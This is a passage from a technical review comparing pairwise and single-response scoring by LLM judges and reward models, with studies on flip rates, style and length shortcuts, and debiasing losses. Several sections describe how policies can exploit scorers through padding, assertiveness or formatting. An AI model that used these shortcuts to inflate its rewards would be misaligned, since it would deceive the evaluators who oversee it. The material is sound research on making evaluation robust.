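Suppose adding a feature to a response raises a judge's assessment of it by half a point on a 7-point scale, whether the judge compares two responses directly or scores each alone in whole marks. In ten pairs, the losing response trails by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0 points. When the feature is added to each losing response, the judge that compares directly reverses the first four verdicts, a flip rate of 40%. The judge that gives whole marks reverses none, even though the feature shifts its assessments by the same amount. Half a point raises a rounded mark by one at most, and a response that lost on whole marks trailed by at least one, so the feature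 can produce a tie but not a win.

Whether this applies to the 9% depends on how Tripathi and colleagues used their scores. They define ties as identical scores and find them in 85% to 93% of matched pairs, but probability-weighted scores such as 6.3 and 6.4 are almost never exactly equal. They must have rounded the scores or taken the most likely mark, at least when counting ties. They do not report which, or whether they counted flips the same way. If they did, rounding accounts for some of the difference between 35% and 9%. If they counted flips with the weighted scores, the difference is better evidence that scores resist the features.

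The tie rates also have a simpler explanation. Both responses in a matched pair follow every instruction, so a judge that applies the criterion correctly gives both a 7, the top of the scale, and an assertive tone cannot raise either score.

Rounding is a weaker explanation for the result of the test with worse but more assertive responses. If assertiveness had added half a point to the worse response, many one-point leads would have become ties, and the better response would have scored higher less often. The accuracy of scores stayed about the same, so assertiveness probably didn't sway the judges when they scored the format of a single response. Checking format is unusually mechanical, though, and scores may be easier to sway when the judge has to assess helpfulness.

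The 35% may also overstate the effect of the features themselves. Averaged over the judges, the flip rates for comparisons were 35.5% for assertiveness, 35.2% for prolixity and 34.9% for sycophancy. It would be a coincidence if three such different features had almost the same effect. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote every response, including many by much weaker models, so the rewriting itself may have caused some of the flips. A neutral rewrite, with no added feature, would have shown how many.

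Scores that are hard to sway can still be inaccurate. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the six chat models in MT-Bench by comparing their answers and by scoring each answer alone, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose considerably in the comparison ranking and less in the score ranking. But the paper lists GPT-4 among the three lowest models in the score ranking, which would put it below Alpaca-13B, a small early chat model. If that is correct, the scores measured quality poorly even before anyone edited the answers.

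### Responses written to mislead a judge

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy against human choices instead of counting flips. They used 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, a test set for LLM judges. In each pair, the worse response looks good but does not do what the prompt asks. One prompt asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The worse response lists applications in transport, medicine and finance, while the better one describes a single robotic vacuum cleaner. For ordinary pairs, the researchers used 1,131 human judgments from MT-Bench.

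On the adversarial pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the better response 52.4% of the time when it scored each alone and 36.1% when it compared them. Scoring each response alone was also more accurate for the other four judges with results for both methods, but the advantage was smaller for GPT-4, at 5.0 points, and for GPT-4o, at 1.9 points, or only six of the 319 pairs. On MT-Bench, comparing was more accurate for four of the five judges, while Llama 3.1 8B was still more accurate when it scored each response alone.

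The researchers also read GPT-3.5's explanations for 100 of its wrong comparisons. In 64 of them, the explanation correctly described the worse response's weakness, but GPT-3.5 still chose that response. Asking for an explanation before the verdict did not help in general, and it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 31.7%.

This led Jeong and colleagues to a hybrid method called PREPAIR. The judge writes a short critique of each response in a separate call, given only the prompt and that response, so neither critique can refer to the other response. In a final call, the judge receives the prompt, both responses and both critiques, and picks the better response. The method needs an extra call for each response, but developers can reuse a critique when the same response appears in another comparison.

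| Judge | LLMBar, alone | LLMBar, comparing | LLMBar, PREPAIR | MT-Bench, alone | MT-Bench, comparing | MT-Bench, PREPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

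PREPAIR raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs for all six judges tested. The reported average improvement of 24% is the mean of the judges' relative gains. The average gain is 11 percentage points, and most of it comes from the weaker judges. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR kept most of the advantage of comparing two responses, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini lost two to three points.

A control condition isolates the effect of writing the critiques separately. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the adversarial pairs was 37.6% when it wrote both critiques while seeing both responses, compared with 54.2% when it wrote them separately. So seeing the other response affected how this judge assessed each one. GPT-4o was equally accurate in both conditions.

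Other changes to the prompt helped about as much. When GPT-3.5 first wrote its own criteria for judging the task, its comparisons were 53.9% accurate, almost the same as with PREPAIR. When the researchers only paraphrased the judge's instructions, it was 46.1% accurate scoring each response alone and 42.3% accurate comparing them, a gap of four points instead of 16. How much accuracy a weak judge loses by comparing therefore depends heavily on what the prompt tells it to look for.

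Comparing also did better on ordinary pairs, but that may partly reflect how the responses were scored. On MT-Bench, Jeong and colleagues used whole marks from 1 to 5 because the human judgments there include ties, and such a coarse scale gives many pairs equal scores. But comparing also won on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, where they used probability-weighted scores. Its advantage there ranged from 3.6 points for GPT-4o to 12.3 for GPT-3.5, so the coarse scale does not fully explain why comparing did better.

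A preference for polished answers could explain some of the rest. In ordinary data the more polished answer is often better, so a judge that overrates polish would gain accuracy there and lose it on LLMBar. Jeong and colleagues instead attribute the advantage to the useful context a second response provides. Their results fit either explanation. On LLMBar's 100 natural pairs, which were not designed to mislead, the two methods differed by at most four points, and neither was consistently ahead.

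The adversarial pairs may be the more relevant test for training, because a policy that exploits its scorer will probably write more responses that look better than they are.

### Repeating the same judgment

When researchers edit a response and ask a judge for a new verdict, they also need to know how often the verdict would have changed without the edit. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini repeat the same judgments 50 times on 29 tasks, each with two good responses by different models. On average, 13.6% of the comparisons disagreed with the judge's most common verdict on that task.

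Each judge was perfectly consistent on about a third of the tasks, but on eight of the 29, more than 20% of its verdicts disagreed with the most common one. Turning off random sampling reduced the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Tripathi and colleagues read the judges' probabilities directly, so random sampling should not have affected their flip rates much. But close verdicts are also sensitive to changes that should not matter. When Yagubyan reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, the most common verdict changed in five of 20 cases.

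Ranking two responses by scoring each once was also much less repeatable than comparing them once. About 45% of the variance in scores came from repetitions of the same judgment, and a single score typically differed from the average of its repetitions by 0.6 points on a 10-point scale. The average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. If the true gap is 0.36 and each score has independent, bell-shaped noise of 0.6, the better response gets the lower score about a third of the time.

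Yagubyan concludes that comparisons produce winners even where the scores show little evidence of a difference. The small gaps in score may still be real, because with 50 repetitions per response, noise alone would produce an average gap of only about 0.1 points. Both responses also averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to differ. Without human judgments of the same pairs, we cannot tell whether the comparisons reflected small differences in quality or a consistent preference for one style.

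### Louder, longer and happier speech

The text judges in the studies by Tripathi and Jeong date from 2024 or earlier, and Yagubyan's newer one, GPT-4.1-mini, is from 2025. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested six models that assess the quality of recorded or synthetic speech, including a more recent one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026. They changed one property of a clip at a time and recorded both comparisons and scores. Fifteen listeners judged a sample of the same pairs.

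When the researchers made a clip six decibels louder, all five judges that can compare clips favoured the louder version, at rates from 54% to 62% with ties counted as half. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, but its scores for single clips did not change significantly. Another judge, SQ-LLM, favoured the louder clip in 59% of comparisons but gave both clips in every pair the same score on its 5-point scale. Human listeners share this shortcut, favouring the louder clips at a rate of 61%.

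The judges relied more than human listeners on the amount of content. Huo and colleagues paired simplified sentences with fuller versions that had the same meaning. The judges preferred the fuller version in 71% of comparisons, and the listeners preferred it in 55%. Padding the short clip with silence or repeating it did not make the judges prefer it, so they were not simply rewarding duration. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length barely changed its preference for the fuller version, from 70.1% to 69.5%. When the judges scored each clip alone, they again showed no consistent preference for the fuller version.

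Some of these cases look like the rounding example. When the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, a judge called UniSRM chose the padded version in only 7% of comparisons, although 86% of its scores stayed the same. The judge could detect the silence, but its whole-number scores usually did not reflect it. One of the six models is a Bradley-Terry reward model, which scores one clip at a time and can output any number. Its scores fell significantly when the clips had added silence or were quieter. At least in speech, then, scoring alone does not by itself make a model insensitive to such changes, but this does not settle whether reward models for text behave like LLM judges that score alone.

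In a few cases, the scores changed but the comparisons did not. Added silence raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores by about half a point out of 10, while its comparisons stayed near 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave angry recordings higher scores than neutral ones of the same sentence by the same speaker, but chose them in only 48% of comparisons. A judge that scores each response alone can therefore have shortcuts that comparison would remove.

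In a comparison, the order of the clips can also decide the verdict. In the tests with emotional speech, swapping the clips changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's preference rate for the same clip by an average of 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huo and colleagues averaged over both orders, so this does not distort the rates above. A developer who collects labels for such pairs in only one order would get mostly noise from position.

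Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that comparing responses can still lead a strong recent judge to rely on shortcuts. They leave open whether the same is true for text, where GPT-4o's small gap on LLMBar suggests that the difference between the methods shrinks as judges improve. Repeating both text experiments with current models would test whether it does.

### Ratings and comparisons by people

People may differ from LLM judges in whether comparing responses makes them easier to sway. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Bansal, Dang and Grover collected 7-point ratings of single responses and choices between two responses from both people and AI models. They converted the ratings into preferences, which disagreed with the choices in about 60% of cases.

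Most of this disagreement probably comes from cases where one method gives a tie and the other picks a winner, rather than from the two methods picking opposite winners. In 500 comparisons, human annotators called the responses equal 30.9% of the time when comparing them directly and gave them equal ratings 40.8% of the time. When the ratings did produce a winner, they agreed with the direct comparison more often than not.

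Where the two methods differed, annotators tended to give denser responses higher ratings when scoring them alone, but to favour accuracy when comparing them. Density is a superficial feature, like wordiness, so comparison seems to have made people rely less on a shortcut here. One explanation is that seeing two responses together helps readers notice mistakes in either one. A reader might give a high mark to a response that confidently claims water boils at 100 degrees on Mont Blanc, but check the claim if another response says 85 degrees. Comparison helps an LLM judge less if it already has the right answer, and doesn't help at all if the judge is told to check format.

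Bansal and colleagues also found that evaluators who made comparisons preferred models aligned with comparison data to models aligned with ratings. This preference disappeared when evaluators gave ratings instead. An experiment that trains models on each kind of label can therefore favour one kind through its choice of evaluation method.

Researchers who measure perception have long had reasons to prefer comparisons to ratings. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, point out that people use rating scales differently, and that one person's use can change from day to day. The makers of LIVE, an image quality dataset, collected ratings in seven sessions, each limited to one type of distortion, and then had to run eight more experiments to put the scores on a common scale. Comparisons avoid this calibration, are easier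 for untrained people, and generally detect smaller differences with less error.

Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, give a simple model of why. A rater perceives the strength of some quality in an item, for example how toxic a comment is, as

$$\theta = \sum_k X_k\,\omega_k$$

where $X_k$ are the item's features and $\omega_k$ is the weight that this rater gives to each. To label a comment toxic or not, the rater checks whether $\theta$ exceeds a personal threshold. Two raters who perceive the same strength can therefore give different labels because one of them is stricter. To compare two comments, a rater only needs the sign of

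$$\theta_1 - \theta_2 = \sum_k \big(X_{1k} - X_{2k}\big)\,\omega_k$$

and the threshold drops out. In simulations, comparisons gave more accurate results than a majority vote over yes-or-no labels under most conditions in which raters differed. Ratings on a 7-point scale carry more information than yes-or-no labels, so the advantage over them may be smaller.

Comparing two responses, like subtracting one rating from the other, removes differences in strictness between raters, but not a preference for a shortcut that the raters share. When one LLM judge scores every response, there are no other raters whose strictness could differ, so this advantage largely disappears. Comparison may still be more sensitive, but a more sensitive judge also responds to smaller differences in length or tone.

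Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk generally recommend making people choose, without allowing ties. When the choices are used to train a reward model, raters may decide close comparisons by length and so teach the model a shortcut. Letting an LLM judge declare ties does not necessarily prevent this. In a study by Tripathi and colleagues, LLM judges could declare a tie when both responses followed every instruction, but they did so at most 7.3% of the time.

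## Do reward models trained on ratings rely less on shortcuts?

Experiments that train some reward models on ratings and others on choices provide more direct evidence, though most of them measure accuracy rather than reliance on shortcuts. The flip rates of LLM judges can't be used to answer this question, because a trained reward model usually scores one response at a time, whether it learned from ratings or from choices.

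### Ratings and choices for the same responses

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had both ratings and choices for the same pairs of responses. They fitted reward models to each kind of label, starting every time from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For the choices, they also introduced a scaled version of the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the raters found the chosen response slightly better, 2 if better and 3 if much better. For the same gap in scores, a strong preference therefore changes the model three times as much as a slight one.

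| Reward model | Labels | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | Ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Choices | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | Choices | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | Both | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry, then regression | Both | 92.2 | 84.9 |
| Model that reads both responses at once | Choices | 90.0 | 80.0 |

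*Accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent. Chat-Hard is one of its four categories.*

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points on RewardBench. The researchers reported each model's highest-scoring checkpoint on that benchmark, and choosing checkpoints this way could by itself produce a gap of this size.

Training on ratings first and then on choices worked best. A second stage that used pairs made from the ratings did not improve on the regression model, so the gain seems to have come from the raters' own choices.

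None of these results measures reliance on shortcuts directly, but Chat-Hard comes closest because it includes LLMBar's adversarial pairs, in which the worse response looks good. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model trails regression by 3.9 points on Chat-Hard, while the scaled version trails by only 0.7. Both versions compare two scores in the loss, so that comparison does not seem to explain the ordinary version's lower score.

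Scaling the loss might weaken shortcuts based on style, but the researchers did not test this. Raters were told to call a response "slightly better" only if both responses were equally correct and followed the prompt equally well, so these choices depended on clarity, formatting or taste. The scaled loss gives these choices a third of the weight of "much better" ratings, which usually reflect a difference in correctness or in following instructions.

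The instructions also told raters, who could not declare a tie, to choose the shorter response if two were otherwise equal. The researchers then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. Both rules work against the length shortcut that forced choices can create, so the near-equal accuracy of the two methods may not hold for datasets without such rules.

### Length after policy training

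Wang and colleagues also measured the length of trained policies' answers. One comparison used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Answers averaged 1,729 characters before this training, 1,609 after training on pairs made from the ratings, and 1,502 after training on the raters' choices. The rule about ties may explain why training on the choices shortened answers more.

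A comparison using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, suggests the opposite. Answers averaged 1,843 characters with a reward model trained on ratings and then choices, and 1,506 with one trained only on ratings. But the ratings-only model was an older one built on a different language model, with a RewardBench score of 88.8, and its policy went through one round of training instead of two. The algorithm also affected length as much as the reward model did. When the researchers kept the first reward model but replaced PPO with REINFORCE, the average rose to 2,200 characters.

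### High accuracy with a strong preference for style

The model trained on ratings and then choices scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the standard accuracy ranking, after a final adjustment that extrapolated its weights. That was the highest score among more than 140 reward models in October 2024. On RM-Bench, it was right in 92.2% of easy comparisons. But on hard ones, where the worse response has the more elaborate style, it was right in only 48.0%, which is worse than guessing.

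The RM-Bench figures come from a follow-up paper, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). This time the team collected only choices, more than 40,000 of them, and used them to train reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the scaled loss. For comparison, they trained another model on the earlier HelpSteer2 choices alone. That comparison model scored 91.0% on easy comparisons and 64.5% on hard ones, a gap of 26.5 points. The older model, which was trained on ratings first, had a gap of 44.2 points.

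This is weak evidence against the idea that ratings keep a reward model from relying on style. The two models use the same preference data but differ in their starting language model and final adjustment, and either difference could explain the larger gap.

The follow-up gives much clearer evidence about the effect of the training data. The researchers used the same loss and starting model to train one reward model on English prompts about general topics, science and code, and another on prompts in 13 other languages. Both were right about 85% of the time when the good and bad responses were concise. When the bad response became longer, the English model's accuracy fell by 24.8 points and the multilingual model's by 6.4.

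A third model, trained only on code, had the largest style gap, with 94.0% on easy comparisons and 52.2% on hard ones. Its raters were told to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. Since the data alone can change the gap this much, an experiment on the effect of the loss has to hold the data fixed.

Style affected the English reward model more than the multilingual one, but training against the English model produced the better policy. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with responses scored by an LLM judge, the starting policy scored 62.4. Training raised this to 69.8 with the multilingual reward model and 87.0 with the English one. The judge may favour long or formatted answers. But the English model was also more accurate on JudgeBench, which tests whether a scorer can recognise correct answers (73.7% against 69.4%), so it may have rewarded real quality that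 the multilingual model missed.

### Treating each response as a win or a loss

A reward model can also learn from choices without comparing scores in its loss. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, split each pair into two separate examples, marking the chosen response as a win and the rejected one as a loss. A classifier then predicts from a single response whether it won. With the usual classification loss, a pair contributes

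$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)\big) - \log\big(1-\sigma(r(x,y_r))\big)$$

The score is now the log-odds that a response wins against a typical opponent. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so it does not need the Bradley-Terry formula's exact probabilities. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-N sampling, but the penalised objective in RLHF also depends on how far apart the scores are.

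In principle, this loss could rely less on length than the Bradley-Terry loss does. In the earlier example, where raters chose the longer of two equally good responses 80% of the time, the Bradley-Terry loss gave 100 extra words a weight of 1.39. The weight that a classifier learns from the same choices also depends on the responses' overall lengths. Suppose half the prompts have responses of 100 and 200 words, and the rest have responses of 500 and 600. A 200-word response usually wins and a 500-word response usually loses, so length alone predicts wins poorly, and a linear classifier gives 100 extra words a weight of only 0.14. If every prompt had responses of 100 and 200 words, the weight would be 2.77.

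A real reward model takes the prompt as input and could learn what length is usual for it, which would restore much of the shortcut. The dilution would also weaken useful features whose usual level varies between prompts.

The paper's experiments do not test whether reward models trained on ratings rely less on shortcuts. They used responses from six language models to two sets of Anthropic prompts. An existing reward model served as the true measure of quality and supplied the labels, which were wrong more often when two responses had similar scores. Small reward models learned from up to 40,000 labelled pairs, and each picked the best of 500 responses to new prompts. Classifiers generally picked better responses than Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as labelling errors became more common, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

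One reward model defines quality throughout, so if it scores longer responses higher, their length counts as quality. The simulated raters also make mistakes at random, so they never use length to decide close cases, whereas people might.

Sun and colleagues also compared responses to different prompts. These responses usually differ more in quality than two responses to the same prompt do, so the simulated raters make fewer mistakes. Training on these comparisons improved the selected responses, especially when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality.

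However, comparisons across prompts can teach a Bradley-Terry model to reward length. If essays tend to have higher true scores than short factual answers, essays will win most of these comparisons. A regression model can learn to reward length from ratings in much the same way, but comparisons within a prompt avoid this problem. Real raters may also struggle to say whether a good essay is better than a correct one-line answer, whereas in the simulation the difficulty of a choice depends only on the gap in quality.

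### Rewarding the policy for winning

Developers can also bring comparison back during policy training by rewarding a response for beating another. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed reference answer $y^*$ for each prompt. The reward model takes both the policy's response $y$ and the reference as input, and the reward is its estimated probability that $y$ is better, averaged over both orders in which the two can appear. With a reward model that scores one response at a time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the equivalent reward, $\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y^*)\big)$.

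Xu and colleagues argue that this limits reward hacking because the sigmoid flattens out. Suppose padding adds 0.8 points to a response's score. This raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.69 for a response that was level with the reference, but only from 0.95 to 0.98 for one that was already three points ahead. The policy therefore gains little from inflating the score of a response that is already far ahead.

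Padding still raises the reward in both cases, and raises it substantially when the two answers are close. The effect on the policy also depends on the penalty for moving away from its starting point. Xu and colleagues set the penalty's strength to 0.001 because they consider their reward model robust enough to allow large movements. At that setting, a gain of 0.19 would multiply the optimal policy's odds of padding by about $e^{190}$, so the penalty would barely restrain padding. Developers can also get the same flattening without reading two responses together, by applying the same sigmoid to the scores of an ordinary reward model.

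A pairwise reward model was more accurate than a pointwise one on internal test data (69.5% against 65.8%) and on prompts unlike the training data (74.4% against 70.9%). The two were about equal on RewardBench. A 70-billion-parameter policy trained with the pairwise method averaged 52.3 on internal tests, compared with 50.9 for one trained with standard PPO. The pairwise policy did better on six of eight public benchmarks and worse on the other two.

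The researchers credit the gains in reasoning to less reward hacking, but they report no measurements of length or style. The gains could also come from using a more accurate reward model or from giving the reference answer to the model that estimates future rewards.

The method still depends on a pointwise reward model, which picks each reference from several answers written by the starting policy. In a test with a smaller policy, the average score rose from 39.2 with a single random answer as the reference to 41.7 with the best of 30, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50. The researchers suspect that the highest scores become unreliable in larger samples, so a shortcut in the pointwise model could still affect training through the references.

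*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that training image generators against HPSv2, a model that scores images, encouraged over-saturated pictures. It attributes this partly to GRPO dividing each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences. For example, four images with scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 get adjusted rewards of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If those small differences come from stronger colours, training will push strongly towards saturation.

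*Pref-GRPO* replaces each score with the share of comparisons that an image wins within its group. It argues that comparing similar images is more reliable than scoring each one, and that win rates discard meaningless differences in score. But if the comparing model always picks the more saturated image, the four win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the same normalisation gives the same adjusted rewards as before. Win rates help only if the comparisons are less biased than the scores, or if similar images win about equally often. LLM judges flip more often when they compare texts than when they score them, which gives some reason to doubt that comparisons are less biased.

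### What comparison costs during training

Comparing every response with every other also takes many evaluations. Sixteen responses require 120, or 240 if each pair is checked in both orders. Comparing each response with one reference answer per prompt, as in the method of Xu and colleagues, reduces the total to 32. *RewardAnything* adds that the number of pairwise comparisons is a particular problem for reward models that write out their reasoning, because they must generate a long text for each one.

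Its own model avoids this by reading the whole group at once, reasoning about the responses, and then giving each one a score and a rank. This needs only one evaluation per group, but the scores are not comparison-free because each response is scored alongside the others. The model also follows a written principle, such as a preference for concise language without jargon. The principle could include an instruction to ignore length, but in the speech experiments by Huo and colleagues, a similar instruction barely changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's preference for fuller sentences.

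### Reasoning before giving a score

Generative reward models write a critique of a response, then use the critique to give it a numerical score. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained generative models on the same choices as their Bradley-Terry models, using reinforcement learning similar to DeepSeek-GRM's.

| Training data | Bradley-Terry, easy | Bradley-Terry, hard | Generative, easy | Generative, hard |
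|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 choices | 91.0% | 64.5% | 90.7% | 69.9% |
| HelpSteer3, English | 92.1% | 71.1% | 90.5% | 72.1% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 86.5% | 80.0% | 90.7% | 75.1% |
| HelpSteer3, all | 89.4% | 71.9% | 91.2% | 71.2% |

*Accuracy on RM-Bench's easy and hard comparisons.*

Reasoning did not consistently reduce the effect of style. The gap between easy and hard accuracy narrowed from 26.5 to 20.8 points with the HelpSteer2 choices but widened from 6.5 to 15.6 points with the multilingual data. The clearest gains were in mathematics and code. With all the HelpSteer3 data, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 91.4% in mathematics and from 66.1% to 75.0% in code, but stayed at about 74% in chat. Writing a critique probably helps a model check a solution step by step more than it helps the model ignore attractive formatting.

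The two kinds of model also started from different language models. The generative method failed with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the researchers used a 49-billion-parameter model trained for reasoning for that method instead. The benchmark's categories also seem to be weighted differently in the table's Bradley-Terry figures than in its generative ones, since only the generative figures are consistent with the reported overall accuracies. Small differences between the two kinds of model therefore mean little.

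Averaging 32 scores for each response raised the multilingual generative model's overall accuracy from 84.2% to 85.5%, but the gap between easy and hard comparisons stayed at about 16 points. Averaging removes random variation between critiques, but not a preference that most of them share. Even a single critique takes more than 100 times as much computation as a Bradley-Terry score, so the researchers consider generative models much less practical for RLHF.

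## How can a reward model be trained to rely less on shortcuts?

Neither ratings nor written critiques reliably remove a reward model's preference for style, so researchers have also changed the training procedure. Some of their methods need a list of shortcuts to remove, others need a way to edit a shortcut out of a response, and a few need neither.

### Two causes of reliance

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, trace reliance on a feature to two properties of the training pairs: how much more of the feature the chosen responses have on average than the rejected ones, and how the feature correlates with quality. They analysed DPO for a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. The DPO loss then has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss of a linear reward model, so the result also applies to linear reward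 models.

Take a reward model with just two features, quality and length. For each pair, let $\Delta q$ and $\Delta \ell$ be the chosen response's quality and length minus the rejected one's. If the score gaps are small, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, and training settles at the weights that satisfy

$$A\,w_q + C\,w_\ell = 2m_q, \qquad C\,w_q + B\,w_\ell = 2m_\ell$$

Here $m_q$ and $m_\ell$ are the averages of $\Delta q$ and $\Delta \ell$, $A$ and $B$ are the averages of their squares, and $C$ is the average of their product. $C$ is positive when the longer response tends to be the better one. Solving for the weight on length gives

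$$w_\ell = \frac{2\,(A\,m_\ell - C\,m_q)}{AB - C^2}$$

Suppose $A = B = 1$, $C = 0.3$ and $m_q = 0.3$. If chosen responses have a length advantage of $m_\ell = 0.2$, the weight on length is 0.24. If the advantage is 0.09, the weight is zero, because longer responses are chosen only as much as their quality warrants. If there is no advantage, the weight is −0.20, because longer responses are better on average in this data but are not chosen more often, so the model learns to penalize length.

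Balancing a dataset so that chosen and rejected responses have the same average length can teach a reward model to penalize length. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its method, which cancels the average style advantage but not the correlation between style and factual content. When style and content are correlated, the method depends on keeping training close to its starting point.

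Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on a shortcut is nonzero except in special cases, even with unlimited data. One important exception is when raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula on quality alone and the model measures quality exactly. The two terms then cancel, as they do at 0.09. For the model to keep relying on length, something else must be true, such as raters liking length for its own sake or the model measuring quality imperfectly. Both are common, so the weight is probably nonzero for most real data, but the greater length of chosen responses is not enough to explain it.

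A shortcut can also gain weight temporarily. When all weights start at zero, the first update changes $w_\ell$ in proportion to $m_\ell$, regardless of the shortcut's correlation with quality. If training stops early, the model may keep some of this weight.

### A separate output for length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model with two output layers on the same language model. One produces a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. The Bradley-Terry loss uses their sum, so the two scores are trained together to predict the raters' choices. RLHF then uses only $r_Q$.

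An extra loss decides which output learns about length:

$$\big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

$L$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch. Minimising this loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. Another penalty keeps the two layers' weight vectors at right angles, and the researchers fix the vectors' size so that setting the quality weights to zero cannot satisfy both penalties.

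The reward model was trained on about 22,000 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. The rank correlation between its reward and length was 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model, while accuracy hardly changed.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Chosen response longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
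| Rejected response longer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The last two rows show that much of the length preference remained. The chosen response was longer in 66% of the test pairs, so these accuracies imply that the ordinary model picked the longer response about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%. The correlation can be near zero despite this preference because each batch mixes prompts, so the loss controls the correlation pooled across prompts but not the correlation within each prompt.

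Eight students compared responses from policies trained with ODIN to responses from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. They preferred the ODIN policies' responses at all three lengths tested. But ODIN can only remove a feature that can be measured as a number, and Chen and colleagues left shortcuts other than length to future work.

### Penalties on several named features

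PRISM, a method from Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, handles several shortcuts at once. The developer lists them and supplies a measurement $\Phi_j$ for each. Word count is enough for length, while tone might need an LLM judge. PRISM then computes how similar the two responses in a pair are on these measurements:

$$K = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(y_c,x)-\Phi_j(y_r,x)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

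Each term is a kernel, a function that equals 1 when the two responses match on a feature and approaches 0 as they move apart. The width $\omega_j$ sets how quickly it falls. The weights $\alpha_j$ are non-negative and add up to one, so $K$ also lies between 0 and 1. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-\lambda_1 K\big)$$

and a second term, with strength $\lambda_2$, penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each listed feature over a batch.

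The kernel works like the margin in Llama 2's loss, but it is larger when the responses are similar in features such as length and tone. If $\lambda_1 = 1$ and the two scores are tied, a pair that matches on every listed feature has an update factor of 0.73, and a pair that differs widely on all of them has a factor of 0.50. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the listed shortcuts cannot explain the choice.

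Ye and colleagues derive the kernel from a theory in which shortcut edits form a mathematical group, which requires that every edit can be undone. Real edits often can't be undone, since shortening a response may delete facts that no later edit could restore. The loss can still be used in such cases, but the theory's guarantees no longer apply.

The paper reports higher accuracy on several preference datasets that differ from the training data, and less reliance on shortcuts in the trained policies. PRISM's correlation penalty has the same weakness as ODIN's, because it also mixes prompts within a batch and captures only linear relationships. Neither part of the loss directly targets shortcuts that the developer did not list.

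### Giving less weight to pairs that depend on style

*DynaCF* requires a way to edit shortcuts out of responses, but not a numerical measure of each shortcut. Before training, it uses fixed rules to produce versions of each chosen response with plainer formatting, less padding or fewer stock phrases. Simple checks discard versions that differ too much from the original, and versions of mathematics and code must keep the numbers and other key elements.

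During training, the current reward model scores these versions too. Let $\Delta$ be the average absolute change in the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, and let $F$ be the share of versions that lose to the rejected response. The pair's sensitivity and its weight in the Bradley-Terry loss are

$$s = \Delta + \mu F, \qquad \text{weight} = \max(0.1,\; 1-s)$$

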